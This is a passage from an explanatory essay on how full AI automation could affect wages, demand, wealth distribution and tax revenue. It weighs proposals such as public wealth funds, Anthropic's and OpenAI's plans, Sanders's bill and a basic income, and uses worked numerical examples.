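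Fornaro and Wolf see two difficulties. At first, full employment requires lower real wages, and since employers rarely cut pay in money terms, prices have to rise instead. Later, weak spending may call for interest rates below zero, which central banks can hardly deliver. Fornaro and Wolf suggest cutting taxes on labour or subsidising jobs, and stress that they aren't predicting a slump. On this evidence, a collapse in demand is a danger during the transition that governments know how to fight. The abstract of *The AI Layoff Trap* that Ganz quotes is also limited to "a transitioning economy".

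### Mass production without a middle class

A subtler version of the worry concerns which goods would lose their buyers. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2025) assumes that people buy goods in a fixed order, starting with necessities, until their money runs out. Mass production makes each good cheaply, but a company has to pay skilled staff to run the operation however little it sells, so mass production is worthwhile only for goods with many buyers.

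Suppose each good costs $1 a day. Unskilled workers earn $10 and buy the first ten goods on a list, and skilled workers earn $16 and buy the first sixteen. Companies can mass-produce a good for 50 cents, and they charge $1 because that is what it costs to make by hand. Then AI replaces the skilled staff and skills lose their value, so everybody earns $10 and the last six goods lose all their ordinary customers. The makers of the first ten goods earn more profit, since they have the same customers as before and no skilled staff to pay.

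Owners still spend their profits in this economy, but on luxuries that workers make by hand. Saint-Paul assumes that there are very few owners and that they buy a vast range of things, so no single luxury sells enough to justify mass production. On the numbers above, workers would spend half their time producing the ten ordinary goods and the other half making luxuries for the owners.

Self-interest is a poor guarantee that the owners of automated firms will share their profits, though some people hope they would support a basic income to keep their customers. In Saint-Paul's model, the maker of the sixteenth good would want a 75 percent tax on profits, paid out equally, because that would raise everybody's income to exactly $16. If the government couldn't collect that much, the same owner would rather block AI and keep the middle class. But the makers of necessities don't need richer customers,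 and they would be paying the tax too. If companies buy influence with money, the makers of necessities outbid the others, because owners' total profits are highest with AI and no redistribution.

Saint-Paul's gloomy result depends heavily on monopoly. Each company controls its own technique, so the price stays at $1 even though the good costs 50 cents to make. If rivals could copy the technique, competition would push the price towards 50 cents, and an income of $10 would buy twenty goods, more than skilled workers could afford before. The model also assumes a paid job for everyone able to work. Under full automation, machines could make the luxuries too, and the workers would have no wages to spend on the first ten goods.

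### An economy with no one to serve

The best answer to the fear that lost wages would cause a slump is that owners' spending and investment can supply the demand. This also makes it possible to imagine an economy that keeps growing without most people, and perhaps without anyone.

In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander described a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor hopes to improve the world, its workers have families to support, and its customers have children to drive around. He then imagined a series of changes that each raise profits. Software designs the batteries, robots build them, an algorithm runs the company, an automated fund owns the shares, and the customers become lorries that carry ore from one mine to another. After these changes, nobody is left who wants anything from the company. Alexander called an economy of such companies an "ascended economy".

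Nothing in physics or accounting rules this out. Suppose a mining robot digs up enough ore in its working life to make ten tonnes of steel, and a new robot takes two tonnes to build. Each generation of robots could then build a next generation five times as large, and gross domestic product would rise quickly. In the 1930s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything except what its workers needed to live on, and an economy without workers could reinvest all of its output.

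*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) defines a breakaway point, beyond which savings from capital income alone can pay to maintain the machines and extend automation. Suppose that this costs 30 a year and that owners save half of their capital income. When capital income is 40, owners save 20 and workers' savings have to supply the other 10. Once capital income reaches 60, owners save 30 and can cover the full cost themselves. Beyond this point, the economy no longer depends on most people's work or savings, and their spending is a small part of demand.

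Alexander saw the main objection, which is that somebody would have to pay to set up a loop of mines and robots that served nobody, and it is hard to see why anyone would. The first companies sell to people, later ones sell to those companies, and people own the shares at the end of every chain. Investors would also lose faith in a chain of factories with no final customer, and its value would collapse, as when a bubble bursts.

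This is persuasive as long as investors eventually want to consume something, but not all of them do. Fornaro and Wolf assume that capitalists value wealth for its own sake because, according to research they cite, this describes the saving of the richest 1 percent of Americans well. An AI agent whose owner judges it only by a bank balance doesn't plan to consume anything either, and a firm whose owner nobody can trace may keep accumulating money indefinitely. So an ascended economy would more likely come about through neglect than through anyone's plan, as one part of an economy that still served some people. Alexander didn't expect it to happen in this form, because he thought much more capable AI would change everything first.

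Nick Bostrom describes an extreme version of this idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which many AI minds compete for work and nobody can restrain the competition. Leisure, play and perhaps consciousness use resources, so minds that do without them win. The result could be a society with astonishing technology in which no being is conscious and nothing matters to anyone, which Bostrom calls "a Disneyland without children". In Perrier's terms, every remaining participant would be a tool or a delegate with nobody to act for, and it would make no sense to ask whether the outcome was efficient.

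Two of Bostrom's assumptions are open to doubt. Minds without consciousness might not be able to do everything conscious minds do, or the winning AI systems might be conscious and enjoy their lives, in which case the economy would serve them. Competition also puts the most pressure on those who have to earn a living, and an owner who lives on capital doesn't have to outcompete anyone.

An owner who spends anything would still fall behind a fund that spends nothing. If machines return 20 percent a year, the wealth of an owner who spends 5 percent of it annually grows by about 15 percent a year, while the fund grows by 20 percent. After fifty years the owner is roughly a thousand times richer, but their wealth has shrunk by 88 percent relative to the fund's. They could buy almost anything that machines make, but they might still lose every auction for land, and they would depend on property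 laws that the fund could spend far more money trying to change.

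## Would private savings and existing welfare states be enough?

An owner who loses ground to a fund that never spends is still enormously rich. Somebody who lives on a wage has a more urgent problem. When reporters asked Mechanize about this in April 2025, Besiroglu replied that people also receive rents, dividends and welfare. Six months later the company's founders turned that remark into an argument. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, give what is probably the fullest account by supporters of full automation of how people would live without wages. It has five premises:

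1. Full automation will make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to stay alive.
2. Output will grow at least tenfold, because firms can add digital workers and robots by the trillion.
3. Most families already own something, such as a retirement account or a house, and in a much richer world even a small holding will keep them comfortably.
4. Countries spend a larger share of their income on welfare as they get richer, so governments will look after people who own little.
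5. Rich people have too little political power to prevent this.

Barnett and colleagues conclude from these that most people will live far better than anyone we now call prosperous. They cite child labour as a precedent. Children on farms once worked from about the age of five. Machines made families richer, parents stopped needing their children's earnings, and laws against child labour followed. Barnett and colleagues expect adults to stop working in much the same way. But children who stopped working lived on their parents' rising wages, and under full automation nobody in the household would have a rising wage.

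They also compare humanity's future with the present life of Qatari citizens. They write that migrants make up about 94 percent of Qatar's workforce, and that only citizens, the other 6 percent, can claim most welfare benefits. Citizens have a minimum pension of over $5,700 a month and can retire early at 50. In their comparison, full automation would put everyone in the citizens' position and machines in the migrants'. The trouble with the comparison is that Qatar's wealth comes mainly from natural gas, which the state sells, sharing the proceeds with a few hundred thousand citizens. Qatar is good evidence both that a government can distribute income its people did not earn and that the government decides who counts as its people.

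Barnett and colleagues admit that anyone with negligible capital could be "out of luck" and might even starve. They think this risk is small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies", but that group excludes most people. Roughly one person in six lives in a high-income country, and some of those countries, including Qatar, are not democracies.

### Would the money arrive in time?

Economists disagree about whether wages would collapse. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on what happens to people whom the economy no longer needs, reports that Barnett had earlier guessed there was a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2045 and a two in three chance by 2125. Since Barnett and colleagues want to show that people would be fine even in the worst case, it is fair to assume that wages do collapse and see what follows.

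Barnett and colleagues write that there is no scenario in which most people lose their jobs to machines without massive gains in output. Acemoglu and Restrepo's "so-so technologies", such as the touchscreens that saved the café only $10 a day, are a small-scale counterexample, and a whole economy could to some extent replace workers with similarly small gains. Barnett and colleagues would reply that firms won't stop at replacing existing workers, because they can keep adding machines, and that this is where the tenfold growth comes from. I find this convincing about the long run, but firms have to build the machines, power stations and factories, which takes years.

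Korinek and Suh's simulated economies with AGI eventually grow by 18 percent a year. Even an economy that grew that fast from the first day would take 14 years to become ten times larger. In their fastest scenario, wages collapse after about three years, when output would be only 1.6 times its starting level even with 18 percent growth from the first day.

### How much capital is enough?

Some algebra shows how much a person would need to own. Let Y be output before full automation and a the share of it that goes to capital. A person earns a wage w and owns a share s of all the capital, so their income is w + saY. Full automation multiplies output by g and turns all of it into capital income, so the same person now gets sgY. The two incomes are equal when

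s = w / (Y(g − a))

In the earlier example of ten people, output is 100, capital's share is 0.4, each wage is 6 and output grows tenfold. Each person must therefore own 6 / (100 × 9.6), or 0.625 percent, of the capital to keep their income. The nine workers together need 5.6 percent, and they came out ahead because they owned 10 percent. A worker who owned no capital would have no income, however large g is. If the nine had owned 5 percent between them, each one's income would have fallen from 6.2 to 5.6 despite the tenfold growth.

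The formula is very sensitive to timing. If wages vanished when output had grown only 1.6 times, the nine would need 45 percent of the capital. With their 10 percent, each one's income would drop from 6.4 to 1.8, and at 18 percent growth it would take more than seven years to recover. They would need money to live on during those years, and the obvious thing to sell is their capital, which they would then no longer own when the boom arrived.

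### Who owns the capital now?

Barnett and colleagues are right that most families own something. The Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments* reports that in 2025, 85 percent of American adults had at least one asset from a list that included a home, a pension, a savings account and a life insurance policy. The other 15 percent, about 40 million people, had nothing on the list. About 61 percent of adults had a tax-preferred retirement account. Among non-retirees with family incomes under $25,000, only 15 percent had a retirement account.

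The amounts households hold are much less equal. The poorer half of American households held 2.5 percent of the country's net worth in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%*. CBS News reported that the richest 1 percent held 31.7 percent in the same quarter, the highest share since records began in 1989. The poorer half holds 5.2 percent of the money in workplace and similar retirement accounts (Federal Reserve, *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Bottom 50%*) and 1.1 percent of company shares and mutual funds (Federal Reserve, *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*).

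Wealth looks more equally distributed in Britain. According to the Office for National Statistics' *Household total wealth in Great Britain* (2025), the least wealthy half of households held 10 percent of all wealth in 2020–22, the same share as the richest 1 percent.

If the poorer half earns a quarter of all wages, and wages are 60 percent of output, as in the example, the group's wages are 15 percent of output. For each kind of wealth, the table gives the growth in output that would replace those wages under the break-even formula, if the group's share of all capital income equalled its share of that kind of wealth.

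| What the poorer half owns | Its share | Growth that would replace its wages |
|---|---|---|
| American net worth, 2025 | 2.5% | 6.4 times |
| American retirement accounts, 2026 | 5.2% | 3.3 times |
| American company shares and mutual funds, 2026 | 1.1% | 14 times |
| British household wealth, 2020–22 | 10% | 1.9 times |

So whether a tenfold increase is enough for Americans depends on which assets earn the income from machines. Shares are the closest most people can get to owning part of an automated firm, and on that measure the poorer half would lose. A house saves its owner rent and might become very valuable if land became scarce, but the owner would have to sell it or let a room to buy food. A car earns nothing. A traditional pension pays a fixed or wage-linked sum, so its holder wouldn't starve but wouldn't share in the growth.

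The British figure also makes households look better off than they are, for similar reasons. Physical possessions, such as vehicles and household contents, make up almost all the wealth of the poorest tenth. The median renting household had £40,800 in total wealth, but only £900 of it was in savings and investments after debts. The ONS also warns that its data are less reliable than usual, because it had to interview people by telephone during the pandemic and reached too few renters.

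All these figures treat half a country's households as if they shared their wealth. The poorer half of Americans had a combined net worth of $4.28 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%*. That is about $64,000 per household, and many have far less. For a family that spent $50,000 a year and had no other income, $64,000 would last about fifteen months, if it could sell everything it owned.

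In the Federal Reserve survey, 9 percent of non-retired people who had been laid off in the previous year had cashed out retirement savings, compared with 4 percent of other non-retired people. Thirty percent of adults said they couldn't cover three months of expenses by any means, including borrowing. So the workers who lost their jobs first would probably be the first to sell their share of the automated economy, and they would sell it to people who could afford to wait.

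It can still make sense to own shares. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that stocks made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, helped by the AI rally. A middle-class couple with a decent retirement account might do extremely well out of full automation. But private savings would leave out tens of millions of people in the United States alone, who would depend on the welfare state.

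### Where would $150,000 come from?

Barnett and colleagues write that if American tax revenue rose tenfold along with output, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year on average.

The arithmetic holds up well. The U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) shows federal receipts of $4,485 billion in the first ten months of the 2026 fiscal year, or about $5.4 trillion at an annual rate. Ten times that is $54 trillion. Paying $150,000 to each of about 270 million adults would cost $40.5 trillion, and the remaining $13 trillion or so would be more than twice what the government now spends on everything except Social Security, the public pension system. Pensions would take three-quarters of federal revenue, whereas Social Security now takes about 31 percent. If Social Security instead grew tenfold and the government shared it among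 all adults, each would get about $60,000.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that revenue would rise in proportion to output. *Future tax policy*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, puts labour's contribution at about three-quarters of federal tax revenue. In the ten months of Treasury figures, individual income taxes and social insurance contributions made up 87 percent of receipts, and corporation tax less than 7 percent. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood write in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that these tax bases may erode "precisely when the need for redistribution is greatest".

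The loss would be less than three-quarters of revenue, because there would be an enormous amount of capital income to tax. If wages are 60 percent of income and provide 75 percent of tax revenue, while capital is 40 percent of income and provides 25 percent, then a dollar of wages yields twice as much tax as a dollar of capital income. Turning all income into capital income at today's rates would cut revenue to 62.5 percent of what it would otherwise be. Revenue would rise about sixfold instead of tenfold, and the $150,000 would become about $94,000. With the lower labour share that the Bureau of Labor Statistics now reports, it would be nearer $80,000.

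Either sum would be a fine income for a person without a job. The transition is again the bigger difficulty. If wages disappeared when output had grown 1.6 times, revenue would be about the same as it is now. Sharing it equally among all adults would give each of them $20,000 and leave nothing for hospitals, the army or interest on the debt.

Even the later figure depends on governments collecting tax on capital at today's average rate, which is harder than taxing wages. Shareholders mostly pay no tax on gains in their shares until they sell. Companies can deduct much of what they invest, so a firm that put all its income into more machines might report little profit. In the first eight months of fiscal 2026, during a boom in AI spending, receipts from individual income and payroll taxes rose while corporate income tax receipts fell, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly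 Budget Review* (2026). A government could change the rules, but that would mean designing and passing a new tax system rather than relying on the existing welfare state.

Long (2026) argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* that such worries are overstated and that governments shouldn't redesign taxes on the assumption that labour income will fall. That may be good advice for the near term, but it doesn't help Barnett and colleagues, who start by assuming that wages collapse.

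### Do rich countries and rich people share?

According to Barnett and colleagues, public social spending in developed countries has risen from less than 10 percent of output in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent now. They also observe that governments have spent most on people for whom work is hardest and least useful, such as the old, the disabled and parents of small children, and that full automation would put everyone in that position.

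Drago and Laine cite *The Great Leveler*, in which the historian Walter Scheidel argues that large falls in inequality have come from mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and plague, and hardly ever from peaceful political choice. Welfare states did grow with national income, but many also took their modern shape around the two world wars, when governments needed millions of soldiers and factory workers to cooperate. If that need drove their growth, national income alone won't sustain it.

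In discussing the power of the rich, Barnett and colleagues cite research showing that campaign spending has only small effects on how people vote. That is fairly well established, but it doesn't settle whether the rich get the policies they want. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed changes in American policy with the opinions of average and affluent citizens. They found that average opinion had almost no effect on the outcome once they allowed for what the affluent wanted. The result looked less dramatic after other researchers reanalyzed the data and found that the middle class and the affluent agreed on about nine proposals in ten, and that when they disagreed the affluent won only slightly more than half the time.

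Donations do seem to improve access to Congress. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, a political group asked congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the office learned that the visitors had donated to campaigns. So Barnett and colleagues' description of rich Americans' influence on ordinary legislation as "relatively modest" is defensible, though it somewhat understates that influence.

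They regard existing redistribution as their clearest evidence that the rich are politically weak, because the rich would have abolished progressive taxes long ago if they could. But the rich have also had reasons to put up with those taxes. Employers need workers who can read and are well enough to work, and companies need customers. All the data on the political weakness of the rich come from economies in which they needed other people and most income was wages. In the ten-person example, the owner's share of income rises from 42 to 90 percent. Nobody has studied how much political influence donors could buy if they received 90 percent of all income.

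### States that don't need their people

Drago and Laine begin with two reasons why governments and companies treat ordinary people well. People bring in money as taxpayers and workers, and they can threaten the powerful by voting, striking or rebelling. A government that relies on income tax gains when its citizens earn more, so it builds schools. A software company that needs scarce engineers gives them high pay and free lunches.

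AI that replaces workers would remove the money and might weaken the threat. Drago and Laine call the result the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and be governed worse than others. They argue that the state would no longer gain anything by paying for schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers.

The evidence from resource-rich states is mixed, since autocrats with similar resource incomes have shared very different amounts with their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, the number of small children dying per thousand births fell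 from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell from 263 to 109.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share wealth when they fear being overthrown. This supports the reader of Patel's essay who expected redistribution because the alternative was revolution. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolution would work with AI. A ruler who gives in to a threat can take the money back when the threat has passed, and a government with automated surveillance and armed drones might have little to fear from a crowd.

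Some of their evidence is weaker. They mention the Democratic Republic of Congo, where most people are very poor despite an estimated $24 trillion in minerals. But those minerals are still in the ground, so they provide no income, and the country has been through decades of war. The resource curse is also disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian.

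Norway's experience supports Barnett and colleagues' reassurance, which covers only citizens of rich democracies. Its oil fund holds over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Drago and Laine cite research which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. But no country has yet tried democracy with almost no taxpayers. Even in Norway, most adults work and pay income tax, and by Drago and Laine's figures oil supplies only about 30 percent of the state's revenue.

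Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money as one way to tell whether the curse is taking hold. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. If that share rose toward the share oil supplies in Norway, or in Saudi Arabia, where it is 75 percent, governments would have less reason to care whether their citizens could earn a living.

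### When the state is the only paymaster

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*, without assuming that anyone acts maliciously. They argue that large institutions stay roughly in line with what people want partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting or boycotting a shop, but mainly because institutions can't run without people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a clerk can leak a document or quietly fail to enforce a cruel rule.

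If AI does the work of soldiers and clerks, these checks disappear one at a time, without anyone having to plan it. A ministry buys software because it is cheaper, and an army automates because its rival has. Elections would continue, but politicians might rely on AI systems to advise them on what to pass, draft the laws and even interpret existing ones. Citizens' votes could then change very little, even if they voted freely.

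Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution could make citizens' position worse by making them dependent on the state. A government funded by its citizens needs their productivity and cooperation, but it gains power over them if it pays their income instead. A barista on a state income of $94,000 would be comfortable, but a government that disliked her politics could stop the payments, and she would have no wage to fall back on. Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income would make the state, rather than the economy, responsible for protecting people, just as the state had less reason to do so.

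Kulveit and colleagues make a good argument against relying on transfers alone, but it is weaker as a forecast because they give little idea how strong each pressure they describe would be or how long the process would take. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of this kind combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a gradual loss of human influence. If the loss is gradual, people would have time to notice it over several elections.

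### People would still have votes

Barnett and colleagues could answer all this by pointing to pensioners. Retired people can't strike, and employers don't need their labour, yet Social Security is the largest item in the American federal budget. It cost $1,384 billion in ten months, far more than defence. Pensioners get this money because they are numerous and they vote. If full automation put most adults out of work, the jobless would be an even larger group of voters.

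People without wages don't always do so well. A retired American gets an average of about $2,070 a month from Social Security. A disabled adult who has never been able to work gets at most $994 a month in federal Supplemental Security Income, and generally loses it if their savings exceed $2,000. Retirees are the larger group, and more people expect to join them. Nearly every worker hopes to grow old and has parents who already are, so the people who pay for pensions also expect to draw them. The owners of automated firms would have no such reason to support a payment to people without capital. A jobless majority would be a large group, like pensioners, but taxpayers might feel about them as many voters now feel about people on benefits.

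Drago and Laine's other objection is that countries compete, so one that taxed its AI companies to support its people would fall behind one that didn't. Paying $94,000 to every American adult would cost about 8 percent of an economy ten times the present size. A rival that gave its people nothing could invest that 8 percent instead, and over decades the difference would add up. But rich countries already spend a much larger share of output than that on welfare, and they have not fallen behind countries that spend nothing.

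Voters would also have something to bargain with besides their work. An automated café chain owns its machines because courts recognise its title and police will stop anyone who tries to take them. As long as elected governments control the courts and the police, owners need the state, and the state can charge them for protecting their property. This leverage depends on owners being unable to move elsewhere or hire their own protection, and on officials carrying out what voters decide. Kulveit and colleagues expect the last condition to weaken as software replaces the officials.

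Barnett and colleagues are probably right that the welfare state would support citizens of Norway or Denmark for a good while. The prospects look worse for an American who owns nothing, because the US tax system depends on wages, and tax revenue could fall before the gains from automation arrive. A textile worker in Bangladesh may lose her job to machines whose owners pay tax in another country, where she has no vote.

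## What would public funds, dividends and new taxes give people?

Barnett and colleagues relied on the welfare states that rich countries already have. AI companies and American politicians have since proposed new ways to pay people out of the profits of automation. Some would put shares into a fund and pay people the returns, while others would leave the shares with their current owners and tax them.

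A public wealth fund is a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or public needs. Managers of large endowments often spend about 4 percent of the fund each year because they expect to earn at least that much after inflation. At that rate, a $7 trillion fund, about three times the size of Norway's, would pay out $280 billion a year, or about $820 for each of 340 million Americans. A family of four would get about $3,300, which would help but would not replace a wage.

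### OpenAI's discussion paper

OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). It proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings, including people who own no shares. The fund would be national, and AI companies would supply part of the starting money (Fortune, 2026). It would invest widely, in companies that use AI as well as those that make it. This is sensible, because nobody knows whether the profits will go to the makers of AI models, the makers of chips or companies that use AI, such as café chains.

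OpenAI describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". It has collected more than 400 responses and offers research grants of up to $100,000, but it does not say how large the fund should be or how much the companies should contribute. A fund that paid out 4 percent a year would need $81 trillion to give 270 million adults $1,000 a month each. That is roughly the value of all the companies listed on American stock exchanges.

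Altman was more specific five years earlier, in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. He proposed that every year large companies hand over 2.5 percent of their market value in shares and landowners pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land. He guessed that each American adult might receive about $13,500 a year within a decade. If nobody sold their shares, the public would own about 22 percent of those companies after ten years and 40 percent after twenty.

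The Decoder reports that the 2026 paper also covers higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on earnings from AI. OpenAI raises the idea of taxing automated labour too.

### Anthropic's 5 percent

In *Investing in the public benefit*, a statement of 18 October 2026, Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay money directly to "specific populations". Anthropic gives the instability AI could cause for workers as an example of a problem that may need bolder action.

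The prospectus that Anthropic filed eight days later lists the number of shares as 846,840,960, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026), from the Chinese news site 快科技, reported that the share price closed at $121.04 on 3 December, so the shares were worth about $102.5 billion. A 4 percent payout would be $4.1 billion a year, or $12 for each American. If Anthropic gave away the full amount at once, it would come to about $300 for each American or $12.50 for each person on Earth.

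Spreading the money evenly would be a poor use of it. The same $4.1 billion could pay $40,000 a year to about 100,000 people who had lost their jobs. That would change their lives, but American employers lay off well over a million people in a typical month.

Anthropic's board may also add shares worth up to 2 percent of the company to the fund each time the share price settles 50 percent above the previous milestone. The first milestone is $124.50, which is 50 percent above the $83 at which the company first sold shares and less than 3 percent above the December price. The price has to close above a milestone on at least 90 of 120 trading days, so the board cannot add shares before the spring of 2027. If the price reached ten times the original $83 and the board added the maximum every time, the fund would own roughly 15 percent of a company worth about $14 trillion and could pay every American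 about $250 a year.

This fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not by the public, and until Anthropic's board approves rules for it, the board decides who gets the money. The prospectus allows the shares to be sold as well as given away. Accountants treat them as if Anthropic had not issued them, because it in effect still holds them. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that Anthropic's independent trust elects four of the seven directors, so its choices matter a good deal here. The original statement made the commitment subject to stockholder approval, but Token Runner found no mention of a vote in the prospectus, which describes the shares as already contributed.

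Anthropic says that roughly 20 percent of its shares will go to the public good. That figure includes the co-founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their wealth and the company's matching of employees' donations, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). At the December price, 20 percent is about $410 billion, and paying out 4 percent of that each year would give each American $48 a year. This is a very large amount of philanthropy, but laid-off workers have no legal claim to any of it.

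### What Amodei wants from governments

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that lasting job loss is dangerous and that governments should first try to slow it. One measure he proposes is wage insurance. If a barista who earned $40,000 had to take a job at $30,000, the insurance would pay her the difference. Because it tops up the wage from a new job, it would help only people who can find one.

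If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, Amodei would favour long-term support for a large part of the workforce. He suggests a universal basic income, paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or by a higher capital gains tax, but gives no rates or amounts. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described his ideas on regulation and economic disruption as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

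Amodei also suggests universal capital accounts, in which everybody would own investments personally. The United States already has a small version. Under a 2025 tax law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At 7 percent a year, that would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. Personal accounts are harder for a later government to take away than a dividend, but their owners can sell the investments when they need cash.

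### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders released the text of the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in June 2026. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a one-time tax on AI companies that sell more than $200 million a year. They would pay in stock, giving the federal government a 50 percent share. Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI operations, and only those would owe the tax.

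The fund could not sell the stock. Each year Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the fund's average market value on payments to people and on needs such as housing, health care and education. Sanders estimated that the first dividends would be about $1,000 a person. Dividends of that size would take the full 5 percent of a fund of about $7 trillion, leaving nothing for the other needs.

That $1,000 depends on the companies paying dividends, because the fund couldn't raise cash by selling shares. To get $340 billion a year from half the shares, the fund would need the companies to pay out $680 billion in total. All S&P 500 companies together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms aren't profitable yet, so under the bill people might well own a valuable asset long before they received much money from it.

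Economists often like one-time taxes on wealth in theory, since owners cannot avoid a tax on something they have already built. But it is hard to persuade investors that the government will not repeat the tax. A start-up with sales of $150 million might also hesitate to grow if the tax applied to companies that reached the threshold later. When Roll Call reported on the bill, it had no bill number and was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

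President Trump has shown interest in a looser version. That same month he told reporters he would meet AI companies and spoke of "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", but he proposed no amount. He may not need a new law to start, since in 2025 his administration took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel by converting government grants into shares.

Any of these funds would pay more in a larger economy. If output and a $7 trillion fund both grew tenfold, the fund would pay each American about $8,200 a year. A family of four would get about $33,000, roughly today's official poverty line for a household that size.

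How much of the automated economy the fund owns matters more. Ten times the current output would be about $1 million a year for every American. If all of it were capital income, each 1 percent of the nation's capital would earn about $10,000 per person a year, though the fund would have to reinvest some of that to keep its share. A half stake in the AI companies could therefore be worth a lot or very little. If those companies came to earn a quarter of all income, the fund's half would be about $125,000 per person a year. If competition drove the price of AI down to the cost of running it, most of the income would go to whoever owned the land, power stations and cafés, and the fund wouldn't receive it.

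### Basic income

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, regardless of work or need. Paying $1,000 a month to 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or about 60 percent of current federal revenue. In an economy ten times larger, the same share of output would pay each adult about $10,000 a month.

The net cost today would be much less than $3.2 trillion, because most of the money would return to the government as tax. A teacher who received $12,000 and paid $12,000 more in tax would have the same income as before. As wages disappeared, fewer people would be able to pay the extra tax, so the net cost would rise towards the full $3.2 trillion and the owners of capital would pay nearly all of it.

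Alaska has the closest thing to a basic income in the United States. Since 1982 it has paid each resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money, and in 2025 the dividend was $1,000. The Marshall Islands began paying its resident citizens about $200 a quarter in late 2025. Researchers have also run many trials of cash payments, mostly to see how the payments affect recipients' lives and work.

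| Proposal | Source of money | Owner | Recipients | Yearly amount per person | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fund | AI companies, in part | The public | Every citizen | None given | Discussion paper |
| Anthropic's fund | 5% of its shares, perhaps more later | Anthropic | Whomever its board chooses | $12 if all Americans shared a 4% payout | Shares set aside, rules still to come |
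| Amodei's income support | Taxes on companies or capital gains | No fund | A large part of the workforce, or everyone | None given | Essay |
| Sanders's fund | One-time tax of half the stock | Federal government | Americans, plus public services | About $1,000, by his estimate | Bill, unlikely to pass |
| Trump's public stakes | Stakes in AI companies | Undecided | The American public | None given | Remarks to reporters |
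| Basic income of $1,000 a month | Taxes | No fund | Every adult | $12,000 | No federal law |

### Taxing capital when wages shrink

Governments tax wages heavily because wages are easy to tax. Employers report what they pay, and few workers leave the country to avoid tax. Economists have been warier of taxing capital, because people who expect a lower return may save and invest less, which would lower everyone's wages.

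Full automation weakens that last step, since there would be few wages left to protect. Amodei expects sharing growth to be harder than encouraging it. The investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, asked in an interview with Fortune why anyone should "focus on efficiency" if abundance removes the need for it.

Korinek and Lockwood look at how governments should raise money in two stages of automation. In the first, machines take over most work but people still do most of the consuming, and a tax on consumption becomes a good main source of revenue. The usual objection to such a tax, that it discourages work by reducing what wages can buy, matters little if hardly anyone earns a wage.

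In the earlier ten-person economy, the owner had an income of 900 after automation and each of the other nine had 11.1. Suppose the owner spends half, and the government takes a fifth of all spending and shares it equally among the nine. The nine get back what they paid in tax, plus 10 each from the owner's 90. Each ends up with 21.1, almost twice their income before the tax. But if the owner spends only 45 and reinvests the rest, the owner pays 9 and each of the nine gains 1.

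In the second stage, machines use more and more of what machines make, and human consumption becomes a small part of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood argue that governments would then have to tax the AI systems themselves. They compare this to fishing, where catching too many fish now leaves fewer to catch later. The best tax rate depends on how much people care about the future compared with the present.

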